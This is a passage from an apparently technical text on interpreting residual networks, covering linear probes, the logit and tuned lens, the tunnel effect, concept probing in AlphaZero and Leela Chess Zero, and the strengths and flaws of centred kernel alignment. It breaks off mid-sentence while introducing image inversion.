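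Alain and Bengio fitted a probe after each of the 16 additions in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and measured the share of validation images each probe misclassified.

| Stage | Channels | Probe error after each block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| 2 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

Random guessing would give an error of 0.999, and a probe on the input image gave 0.99. The error falls at every addition except the eighth, where it rises from 0.76 to 0.77. About two thirds of the total improvement comes in the last nine blocks.

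The probes also get wider with depth. A probe in stage 4 has eight times as many inputs as one in stage 1, which could make it more accurate even if the features were no better. Comparisons within a stage avoid this problem because the width is constant. In stage 3, every probe has 1,024 inputs, and the error still falls from 0.77 to 0.51.

If the first block of a stage computed the new features and the others only refined them, as the refinement hypothesis holds, the largest drops in the table should come at the start of stages. There is a ten-point drop at the start of stage 4, but the first blocks of stages 2 and 3 bring almost no change, even though the number of channels doubles there. The evidence against the hypothesis is weak, because a block could compute new features that make the class readable only after further processing.

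Alain and Bengio found nearly the same steady improvement in Inception v3, which has no residual shortcuts, so the pattern is not unique to residual networks.

### What pooling hides

The stream of ResNet-50 holds 56×56×256 = 802,816 numbers in stage 1. A probe that read all of them would need about 800 million weights for 1,000 classes, enough to take up gigabytes and memorise many training images. Alain and Bengio avoided this by pooling each channel over all positions, which left one number per channel.

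A pooled probe receives the strength of each feature but not its location. Suppose one channel responds to eyes and another to mouths. A face and a jumble of the same parts give the same two pooled numbers. If a later block detects an eye above a mouth and writes the result to a separate channel, the arrangement survives pooling and the probe improves. The improvement reflects a real computation by that block, but a probe with access to positions might have read the arrangement earlier.

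Pooling also discards more spatial detail in early stages than in late ones. It replaces 3,136 positions with one number per channel in stage 1, but only 49 positions in stage 4, so some of the rise with depth may come from the pooling. If Alain and Bengio pooled the image in the same way, the input baseline lost the most detail, because its probe received only three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Its error of 0.99 would then be weak evidence of what a linear classifier could do with the pixels.

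This problem does not arise after the last block, because the network averages each channel before classifying. A probe on those averages has the same form as the network's final layer.

### New probes and the network's own classifier

In the experiment already described, Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the network's final classifier, unchanged, after each block of the last stage, and accuracy rose gradually from block to block. They could not do this in earlier stages, where the stream has the wrong number of channels for the classifier. Their single-representation network has only one stage, so they could read out a prediction after each of its ten blocks.

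A new probe can always do at least as well on its training data as the old classifier, provided that both read the state after the same normalisation and pooling. The old classifier is one of the candidates that the probe's training can choose:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{E}(Wh_l+b)\bigr]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{E}(W_{\text{out}}h_l+b_{\text{out}})\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the loss, and $W_{\text{out}}$ and $b_{\text{out}}$ belong to the final classifier. A gap between the two sides means that the state contains linearly readable information about the class that the final classifier does not use. For example, suppose the state is $(1,0)$ for cats and $(-1,0)$ for dogs, and the final classifier uses only the second number. A linear probe trained on this state separates them perfectly, while the final classifier does no better than chance. A later block that copies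 the first number into the second would raise the final classifier's accuracy from 50% to 100% without adding any information about the animal.

The fixed classifier has an advantage of its own, which is that its readings at different depths are comparable. In a pre-activation stage, a fixed linear readout $w$ gives

$$w^{\top}x_L=w^{\top}x_l+\sum_{i=l}^{L-1}w^{\top}F_i(x_i),$$

so each change in the score is exactly the amount that one block wrote along $w$. New probes have a different $w$ at every depth, so their scores do not add up in this way.

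Applying the final classifier early is the same as deleting all the remaining blocks. The state then lacks the constant amounts that those blocks normally add, so early predictions can be wrong even when the state contains enough information to identify the class.

Researchers studying language models have run into this problem often. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the *logit lens*, which applies a transformer's final normalisation and output matrix $W_U$ to an intermediate state:

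$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_l]\,W_U.$$

The logit lens gave sensible next-word predictions in GPT-2 but failed in several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that its top prediction was often the input word in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction at most depths differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits.

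Their *tuned lens* adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_lh_l+b_l).$$

The vector $b_l$ adds the average of what the skipped layers would have written, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the state to the coordinates that the output layer uses. Belrose and colleagues train both to match the model's final prediction. An ordinary probe is trained on the correct answers, so it may learn to solve a task that the model gets wrong. Training doesn't reward the tuned lens for this, but the lens could still learn to predict the final output from features that later layers ignore.

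### The tunnel effect

Alain and Bengio's probes improved up to the last block, but in some networks the class becomes readable long before the end. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, divide such networks into an *extractor*, whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a *tunnel*, whose layers compress the resulting representations. They trained networks on 32×32-pixel images, including those in CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet images. They then recorded the first layer at which a probe reached 95% or 98% of the final accuracy.

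| Network | Data | 95% of final accuracy | 98% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | Layer 7 | Layer 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | Layer 20 | Layer 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | Layer 29 | Layer 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | Layer 17 | Layer 17 |

The plain VGG-19 has a clear boundary that stays in place when the threshold rises. ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 has no clear boundary, because raising the threshold by three points moves it by nine layers. The 95% criterion is also looser than it sounds. If a network ends at 93% accuracy, a probe meets the criterion at 88.4%, where it makes two thirds more mistakes than the finished network.

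For ResNets, Masarczyk and colleagues report results for the "conv2" layers, apparently the second convolution in each block. If so, the probes read what each block was about to add to the stream and missed what the shortcut carried. The class might have been readable from the stream earlier in the network than from these additions.

The *numerical rank* of a layer's activations measures compression by counting the directions in which they vary appreciably. It is the number of singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. The rank fell to about ten, the number of classes, in the tunnel of a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. Activations for images of the same class moved closer together, while the class centres moved apart. The rank stayed higher in ResNet-34 and jumped at layer 29, the end of the third stage.

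Compression in the later layers, called the tunnel, makes them less useful for new tasks. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes. In most experiments, accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank of the representations. A layer that separates cats from trucks can discard the differences between kinds of flowers without doing worse on its own task. Accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10.

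The network still depends on its tunnel layers, however. Their weights changed little during the training of VGG-19, but resetting them to their initial values made the network much less accurate. A new probe can read the class at layer 7, but the network's own classifier depends on how the later layers transform the state. Zhang and colleagues had found that resetting a single late VGG layer did little damage, so the network may remain accurate when one tunnel layer is reset but not when all of them are.

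A network might not need the extra layers if it is trained without them. Masarczyk and colleagues trained shorter VGG networks from scratch on five-class tasks, and these did about as well as VGG-19 unless they were shorter than its extractor. In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at layer 4, so adding layers only made the tunnel longer.

### When the tunnel disappears

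The tunnel effect and the steady improvement in ResNet-50 are compatible, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and most of the tunnel experiments had ten. In Alain and Bengio's results, the last probe is 69% accurate, so the 95% criterion sets the threshold at 65.6%. The probe after block 15 reaches only 61%, so the network has no tunnel by this measure.

The depth at which the class becomes readable seems to depend more on the number of classes than on the number of images. ResNet-34 crossed the 95% threshold around layer 20 on CIFAR-10 and around layer 30 on CIFAR-100, although the two datasets have the same number of training images. Within a single network, the depth also depends on how fine the classes are. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found that in ResNet-152, probe accuracy for 300 classes peaked only at the end, whereas accuracy for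 telling animals from objects levelled off around layer 124.

In the most extensive later test, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and fitted 8,604 probes. Their probes pooled each channel to a 2×2 grid, which keeps a little information about position. They measured the tunnel by its effect on new datasets,

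$$r=100\times\frac{\text{probe accuracy at the last layer before the classifier}}{\text{probe accuracy at the best layer}},$$

so a network with no tunnel scores 100. On average over eight new datasets, 39 of the networks scored below 80, which Harun and colleagues call a strong tunnel, and four scored at least 95.

More varied training data weakened the effect. Random cropping and flipping of the training images raised the average score from 64 to 78. Spreading 10,000 training images over 100 classes instead of ten greatly reduced the tunnel, while adding images to each class made less difference. Larger images also weakened the tunnel. Among eight widely used models trained on full ImageNet, including vision transformers and ConvNeXt, only the two versions of ResNet-50 had a tunnel, and it was weak.

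Harun and colleagues also showed that the two ways of locating a tunnel can disagree. In a 17-layer VGG-style network trained on small images, accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9, while the probe for the original classes kept improving and did not reach 95% of its final accuracy until layer 14.

Harun and colleagues could not reproduce one of the original results. Masarczyk and colleagues had trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the first network's extractor with the second network's tunnel, accuracy on the first task stayed at about 92%, which suggested that the tunnel did the same thing whatever the task. When Harun and colleagues tried this with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 74% to 54% on full-sized images and from 64% to 38% on small ones, so the late layers of that network had learned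 something specific to their classes.

The evidence that VGG networks have longer tunnels because they lack shortcuts is weak. In Harun and colleagues' experiments, ResNet-18, which has shortcuts, kept 67% of its accuracy on new data, while a 17-layer VGG-style network kept 77%. They attribute this difference to the larger filters in ResNet-18's first layer, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

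Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, offer another explanation, based on the size of the class scores at the start of training. If these scores are small, the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability, and the network has to make the scores much larger. It does so by aligning each layer's weights with the strongest directions in that layer's input, so that the same few directions grow at every layer. Over 20 layers, a direction that grows by a factor of 1.5 per layer becomes about 3,300 times as large, while one that grows by a factor of 1.1 becomes about 7 times as large. A few directions then dominate the state, and its numerical rank falls.

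They tested this by training ordinary networks and versions whose scores started out smaller. For each network, they recorded how far through it a probe first reached 99% of the final accuracy, and how much accuracy on new data fell between the best layer and the last.

| Network and data | Depth needed, ordinary | Depth needed, smaller scores | Loss on new data, ordinary | Loss on new data, smaller scores |
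|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 67% | 29% | 54% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 68% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 78% | 5% | 22% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 53% | 64% | 64% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | 58% | 58% | 58% | 53% |

Making the initial scores smaller caused ResNets to develop a tunnel, even on ImageNet. VGG-19 hardly changed because its initial scores are already small. Shortcuts may influence the initial scores, but a ResNet can develop a tunnel with all its shortcuts in place. The ordinary ResNets also lost some accuracy on new data, even though their own probes improved to the end of the network. This drop was smallest on ImageNet.

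The last layer is therefore a reasonable default to reuse when the training data are varied and the new images resemble them. An earlier layer becomes more attractive as the new images differ more from the training data. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same tendency for probes on large pretrained transformers.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

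Class labels are a special case because training pushes an image classifier to make them linearly readable at the end. Researchers can use AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, to test for concepts it was never trained to report. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using a residual network to evaluate positions and propose moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in that network.

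The network suits this purpose well. Its main body has 20 layers, nearly all of them residual blocks, and every layer's output has the same shape, 8×8×256, with one position for each square of the board. Without downsampling, the whole body forms a single stage. McGrath and colleagues measured at the outputs of the blocks, which are post-activation.

They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written rules for things like king safety, and they programmed 116 more themselves. To read concept $c$ from layer $l$, they fitted a linear regression on up to 100,000 positions from human games:

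$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(w^{\top}z_n^{l}+b-c_n\bigr)^2+\lambda\bigl(\|w\|_1+|b|\bigr).$$

Here $z_n^l$ contains all 16,384 numbers in the state for position $n$, without pooling, and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero, which limits the probe to a small part of the state. They scored the result on new positions with

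$$r^2=1-\frac{\sum_m(c_m-\hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m(c_m-\bar c)^2},$$

where $\hat c_m$ is the prediction and $\bar c$ the average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they used a logistic version and rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0.

They repeated this at every layer and at many points in training, and plotted the scores on a grid, with depth along one axis and training step along the other. These *what-when-where plots* show several patterns:

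| Concept | Where a trained network makes it readable |
|---|---|
| Number of pieces of one colour | Everywhere, including the input |
| Whether the player can capture the opponent's queen | Increasingly over the first layers |
| Whether there is a threat of checkmate | Increasingly through the whole network |
| Stockfish's overall score | $r^2$ above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Stockfish's assessment of threats and of material imbalance | Best at an early layer, then much worse |
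| Number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Poorly at every layer |

How well concepts could be read from the stream depended as much on training time as on depth. The overall Stockfish score was almost unreadable at first. Its readout began to improve after about 16,000 of the million training steps and levelled off by 128,000. Readouts of many other concepts started to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar plots.

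Part of the gradual rise in probe accuracy with depth comes from the architecture. A 3×3 convolution moves information one square, and each block has two of them, so information needs at least three blocks to cross the board. A bishop's attack on a neighbouring queen can therefore become readable at an earlier layer than an attack from the far corner. A probe for "can capture the queen" then improves from layer to layer as more distant attacks become readable, even if the network handles each distance in a single step.

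The concepts that peak early and then fade are the most informative about the stream. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The information could also remain linearly readable but be spread over more numbers than the penalty on weights lets the probe use. Someone who inspected only the last layer would have missed these concepts, although the shortcuts could have carried them there unchanged.

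A probe can score well without having found the intended concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe on layer 10 predicted Stockfish's score least accurately. In all 12 of those where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish resolves such exchanges by searching further ahead, so its evaluation function does not need to account for them, but AlphaZero's network does. The probe had apparently picked up AlphaZero's own estimate of the position, a different concept that usually agrees with Stockfish's score.

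### A chess transformer's move choices

The probes of AlphaZero test for concepts that people chose in advance. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out move choices at each depth of Leela Chess Zero, a successor to AlphaZero that uses a 15-layer transformer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the later normalisation steps, and passed the result to the part of the network that selects moves. This is a version of the logit lens, and they trace the idea of applying the output layer early to Jastrzębski and colleagues.

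The early readouts of the chess network also played against one another. Their Elo rating, a standard measure of chess strength, rose from 609 after layer 0, the first layer, to 993 after layer 5, 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13. The full network was rated 2,268, about 600 points above the layer 13 readout, which should therefore score only about 3% against it. In ResNets, by contrast, the final classifier improved only slightly from one late block to the next.

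The readouts' ranking of possible moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers. Early readouts ranked greedy captures higher, and later ones ranked checks higher. This looks more like a series of different rankings than the gradual refinement of one, though a readout that skips most of the network may also distort what the layers contribute.

In many puzzles, an intermediate readout ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. After filtering for puzzles that seem to require looking ahead, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved. Of the forgotten solutions, 87% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move.

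With so many readouts per puzzle, some will match the correct move by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore kept only puzzles where, after the correct first move, the full network gave each of its own later moves a probability above 50%. They also found that the network represented the later moves of the solution and that interfering with those representations reduced the probability of the correct move. The solution was thus accessible in the middle of the network and had some influence on the output, but late layers outweighed it. In 63% of cases, the correct move was still the top choice just before the last sublayer.

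### Why a rise does not date a computation

A probe's accuracy can jump at block 9 because the block computes the feature or because it removes something that interfered with the probe. Suppose block 3 writes $s=+1$ for cats and $s=-1$ for dogs to a channel that also contains a lighting effect $n$ of $+2$ or $-2$. The probe reads only this channel, and all four combinations of $s$ and $n$ are equally common.

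| | Bright ($n=+2$) | Dark ($n=-2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat ($s=+1$) | 3 | −1 |
| Dog ($s=-1$) | 1 | −3 |

The best single threshold for separating cats from dogs is right 75% of the time. If block 9 computes the lighting and writes $-n$ to the channel, the channel becomes $+1$ for every cat and $-1$ for every dog, and accuracy rises to 100%. Accuracy rises at block 9 even though the information about the animal has been in the stream since block 3.

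A steady rise is ambiguous in the same way. It might come from many blocks adding evidence, from one early signal becoming stronger relative to the rest of the stream, or from a feature spreading across the image until pooling picks it up. Blocks can also matter where the curve is flat, as the damage from resetting the tunnel shows. Because the stream carries earlier writes forward, high accuracy at block 12 may be due entirely to something block 4 wrote.

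Whether a probe can recover any information at all depends on where it is placed. Alain and Bengio trained a 128-layer fully connected network with one long shortcut around its first half. Probes in the bypassed half recovered no useful signal, but the network as a whole was still learning because the image reached the second half through the shortcut.

Some controls, such as fitting the probe to random labels, can at least rule out simpler explanations for a high score. McGrath and colleagues gave each chess position a random number as its target. No feature of the position predicts that number, so a sound procedure should score about zero on new positions. A high score on the positions used for fitting would show that the probe has enough capacity to memorise them. Alain and Bengio mention this danger as a reason to reduce the number of features.

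A second control applies the same probe to an untrained network to measure how much of the score depends on what the network learned, which the random-label control doesn't measure. Alain and Bengio did this with a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Before training, probe error fell from 8% near the input to 2% deeper in the network, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Random filters followed by a ReLU produce many nonlinear combinations of pixels, which a linear classifier can use to tell digits apart. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) likewise attributes some high scores on untrained transformers to the probe's ability to learn the task.

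Probing an untrained network can also show when a comparison between datasets is misleading. In Leela, probes predicted a later move of the solution with 90% accuracy on solved puzzles and up to 79% on forgotten ones. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so these may be harder for any probe, and the lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that Leela looks ahead less well in them.

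The third control is to fit the probe directly to the input. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports this comparison for an image model that learns without labels. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy rose to 32.2% at the third block and fell to 28.2% at the output. A linear classifier on the raw pixels scored 32.1%, so the peak is weak evidence that the middle of the network had built up information about the class. On handwritten digits, the pixel classifier scored 91.6%, compared with 87.3% for the best block. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model, since its probe read the state at only one position while the pixel classifier used the whole image.

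A feature that passes all three controls is linearly readable because of something the network learned. Researchers still have to examine what each block adds to the stream to find the one responsible, and change the feature to find out whether later layers use it.

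## Comparing layers and reconstructing the image

A probe can detect only what a researcher chose to look for. Two other methods are used to study a layer's whole state. One compares how two layers arrange the same set of images, and the other tries to reconstruct an image from a layer's activations.

### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers usually compare layers with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA measures whether images that are alike in one layer are also alike in another.

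Pass $n$ images through the network. Let the matrix $X$ hold one layer's activations, with a row for each image and a column for each number in the state, and let $Y$ hold another layer's. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The two layers may have different widths, and rotating a layer's state, renumbering its channels or multiplying all of it by one constant leaves the score unchanged.

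Take four photographs: a bright cat, a dark cat, a bright dog and a dark dog. Layer $X$ has one channel that is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and another that is $+1$ for bright images and $-1$ for dark ones. Layer $Y$ has only the animal channel. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\times4}\approx0.71.$$

If the lighting channel in $X$ were ten times as strong, the score would fall to 0.01, although a linear probe could still read the animal perfectly from both layers.

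Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten plain 10-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. CKA picked this layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and methods based on canonical correlation at most 15.1%.

### The grid in residual networks

Kornblith and colleagues compared every pair of layers in a 62-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the similarity scores formed a grid. Block outputs were similar to other block outputs, while activations inside a block were not. Layers in the same stage were also more alike than layers in different stages.

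*Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) reproduced the pattern and found that layers inside blocks largely resembled only themselves. It attributes the similarity of block outputs to the shortcuts, and takes the dissimilarity inside blocks as a sign that each block changes the stream in its own way.

In plain networks, high similarity between layers can be a sign of a problem. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of a plain network to make it deeper. Accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 93.7% with 34 and 91.3% with 66. In the 66-layer network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through, so the late layers were adding little. The same inference is unsafe for the block outputs of a ResNet, because each block adds its result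 to its input, which makes the outputs similar whatever the blocks compute.

### How much similarity the shortcut creates

A simple baseline shows the size of this effect. Suppose a pre-activation stage starts from zero, and across many images each block's write is uncorrelated with every other block's write in all channels. Let the matrix $S_i$ hold the states after $i$ blocks and $F_a$ the writes of block $a$, both with their column means subtracted. For $i<j$, all products between different blocks vanish, which leaves

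$$S_i^{\top}S_j=\sum_{a=1}^{i}F_a^{\top}F_a=S_i^{\top}S_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(S_i,S_j)=\frac{\|S_i^{\top}S_i\|_F}{\|S_j^{\top}S_j\|_F}.$$

If all writes have the same size and spread over the channels in the same way, this equals $i/j$, the ratio Gahtan and colleagues calculated for unrelated writes. If each block writes to its own channels, it equals $\sqrt{i/j}$.

| States compared | Blocks share channels | Blocks use separate channels |
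|---|---|---|
| After blocks 1 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| After blocks 5 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| After blocks 9 and 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Writes of any two blocks | 0 | 0 |

Blocks with nothing in common therefore produce similar outputs and dissimilar writes, a pattern much like the grid that Kornblith and colleagues found. A nonzero starting state would make the outputs even more similar. Because a running sum is enough to produce such a grid, we cannot infer from the grid whether the blocks refine shared features.

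A researcher can estimate the baseline for a real pre-activation stage by recording every write, shuffling each block's writes among the images, and adding them up again. Shuffling keeps the size and spread of each block's writes but breaks the link between blocks. A CKA score is evidence of what the blocks learned to do together only if it differs from the shuffled sum's score.

The images themselves also make layers look similar, because two photographs with nearly the same pixels will probably stay close together in the early layers of any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained ResNet-18. The first layers of these two networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

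To correct for this, Cui and colleagues take each layer's matrix of similarities between images and subtract the part that similarities between the raw images predict:

$$\tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K_0,$$

where $K=XX^{\top}$, $K_0$ is the same matrix for the pixels, and regression supplies $\hat\alpha$. The scores became 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. In a larger test, they checked whether CKA between a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and 50 trained on CIFAR-10 exceeded the level for random networks. At the fourth block, ordinary CKA passed for 0% or 28% of the pairs, depending on how they made the random networks, and corrected CKA for all of them. From the fifth block on, both versions failed almost completely.

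Recent work on convolutional networks has found the same high baselines. In *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026), an untrained ConvNeXt already scored about 0.65–0.70 against the fully trained one on satellite radar images. The paper attributes this to the structure of ConvNeXt's convolutions, though the network's shortcuts and the similarity of the inputs may also contribute. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) tried to find where a network's function changes by comparing successive layers with CKA, but the scores were often too uniformly high to help. In ResNets, comparing whole residual blocks instead of single layers gave clearer results, because small changes add up across a block.

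### Shortcuts in ResNets and vision transformers

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared large ResNets with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a vector for each one. The transformers' states were fairly similar from the first layer to the last. The ResNets divided into stages, and their early and late layers were much less similar.

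Dividing the length of the state on the shortcut by the length of the block's write measures how much the shortcut contributes. This ratio, the inverse of the one Jastrzębski and colleagues used, was much higher in the transformer than in ResNet-50, so each ResNet block changed its stream by a larger proportion. In the first half of the transformer, the shortcuts mainly preserved the vector that the classifier reads, and in the second half they mainly preserved the vectors for the image patches.

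Raghu and colleagues also trained transformers with the shortcuts missing from one block. The states before and after that block had very little in common. When the block was in the middle of the network, accuracy fell by 4%. This is good evidence that shortcuts cause the uniformity of vision transformers, but they did not run the experiment on ResNets. Projection shortcuts and downsampling interrupt the stream between a ResNet's stages, which fits the way its layers group. However, resolution and width also change at each new stage, and those changes could cause the same grouping.

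### Near-identical layers in oversized networks

Some ResNets are far more uniform than this. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets with up to 164 layers, and others up to ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10. In the large networks, long runs of consecutive layers had almost identical representations according to CKA, mostly in the last two stages. They called this pattern *block structure* because it shows up on a map of the CKA scores as bright squares, which cover many residual blocks.

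Whether the pattern appears depends on a network's size relative to its training data. Networks too narrow to show it on the full dataset developed it when Nguyen and colleagues trained them on less data. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, so these connections are not its only cause.

An equivalent formula for CKA explains where the similarity comes from. Principal components are the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance along the $i$-th component of $X$, and let $u_X^i$ be a vector of length 1 that lists each image's position along it. Then

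$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}.$$

If the first component holds nearly all the variance in both layers, CKA reduces to $\langle u_X^1,u_Y^1\rangle^2$. Nguyen and colleagues found such a component in the near-identical layers, which passed it along almost unchanged. When they removed it, the pattern nearly disappeared.

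Two years later, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced that component to a small set of images whose activations were far larger than those of other images. These images had blue backgrounds in one training run of a 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another run of the same design. A few such images can dominate the total squared length of the activations. For example, if 1% of images have activations 30 times as long as the rest, they account for about 90% of the total.

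Leaving out the 10% most dominant images removed the pattern in all three runs tested, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. Filling an image with the colour of its top-left pixel produced larger activations than the original photograph. The large component therefore reflects something as simple as background colour. Because the colour varies from run to run, the near-identical layers of one network look quite unlike those of another.

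The first paper has evidence that does not depend on CKA that the near-identical layers are redundant. Probe accuracy barely improved across them, and deleting residual blocks from the end of the middle stage reduced accuracy only slightly. But the large component can hide smaller changes that matter, so the CKA map alone would not justify deleting anything. A network can also be accurate without the pattern. In the later paper, penalising any first component with more than 20% of the variance eliminated the pattern without harming accuracy, and randomly changing colours during training reduced it.

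### Why a single score can mislead

Dominant images are a natural case of a general weakness. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider two identical copies of a layer's activations for $n$ images and move a single image further and further away in one copy. For an image at a typical distance from the mean, their theorem gives a limit of about

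$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{\sqrt D}{n},$$

where $D$ estimates how many directions the activations spread over. With 10,000 images and $D=100$, the score falls from 1 to 0.001 even though 9,999 images have not moved.

Shifting one image lowers CKA only if the shift is very large, but a smaller shift is enough when a whole class moves. Davari and colleagues shifted one class in the last hidden layer of a convolutional network, in a direction that kept every class on its own side of the decision boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted versions of the layer dropped to nearly zero, while the same linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both.

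Davari and colleagues also retrained networks to produce chosen CKA maps while keeping their original predictions. A network with 85.9% accuracy still reached at least 85.4% when they made its map show all layers as similar, or all as different. Other networks produced maps in the shape of a Christmas tree or a carrot. When wide ResNet-34 networks were given the map of a narrow one, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Ordinary training doesn't aim for particular maps, and Davari and colleagues say that many uses of CKA may never encounter such distortions. But the experiments show that a CKA map places few limits on what a network computes.

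CKA can also miss changes that matter. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted the smallest principal components from layers of the language model BERT and measured how accurately a probe could still do its task. CKA tracked the loss of accuracy much less closely than two other similarity measures did, because it gives small components little weight.

Using too few images causes a different error. When each image is represented by many more numbers than there are images, it is far more similar to itself than to any other image, and these self-similarities dominate the calculation. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA then approaches 1 even for unrelated random data. This is a risk in convolutional networks because their early states are very large. Cui and colleagues'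 score of 0.99 for random networks came from only 20 images, so this bias may have inflated it. The debiased version of CKA that Nguyen and colleagues used excludes the self-similarities.

Theorists have continued to find problems with CKA. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features alone can push linear CKA towards zero, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two models can rank all distances between images in the same order and still have different CKA scores. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) proposes a replacement based on the shape of the data.

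Block outputs within one stage of a ResNet share a channel numbering, so a researcher can take the cosine between one image's states at two depths directly. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) makes this point and compares the cosine with CKA in 9-layer fully connected networks. Without shortcuts, CKA with the last layer could be high where classification accuracy was low. But shortcuts build similarity into the cosine as well, so it also needs a baseline.

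### Rebuilding the image

Similarity scores don't show what a layer has kept from a particular photograph, so researchers try to reconstruct the image from the layer's activations.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, search for an image whose activations match those of the original. If $\Phi(x)$ is the layer's response to image $x$, and $x_0$ is the original, they minimise

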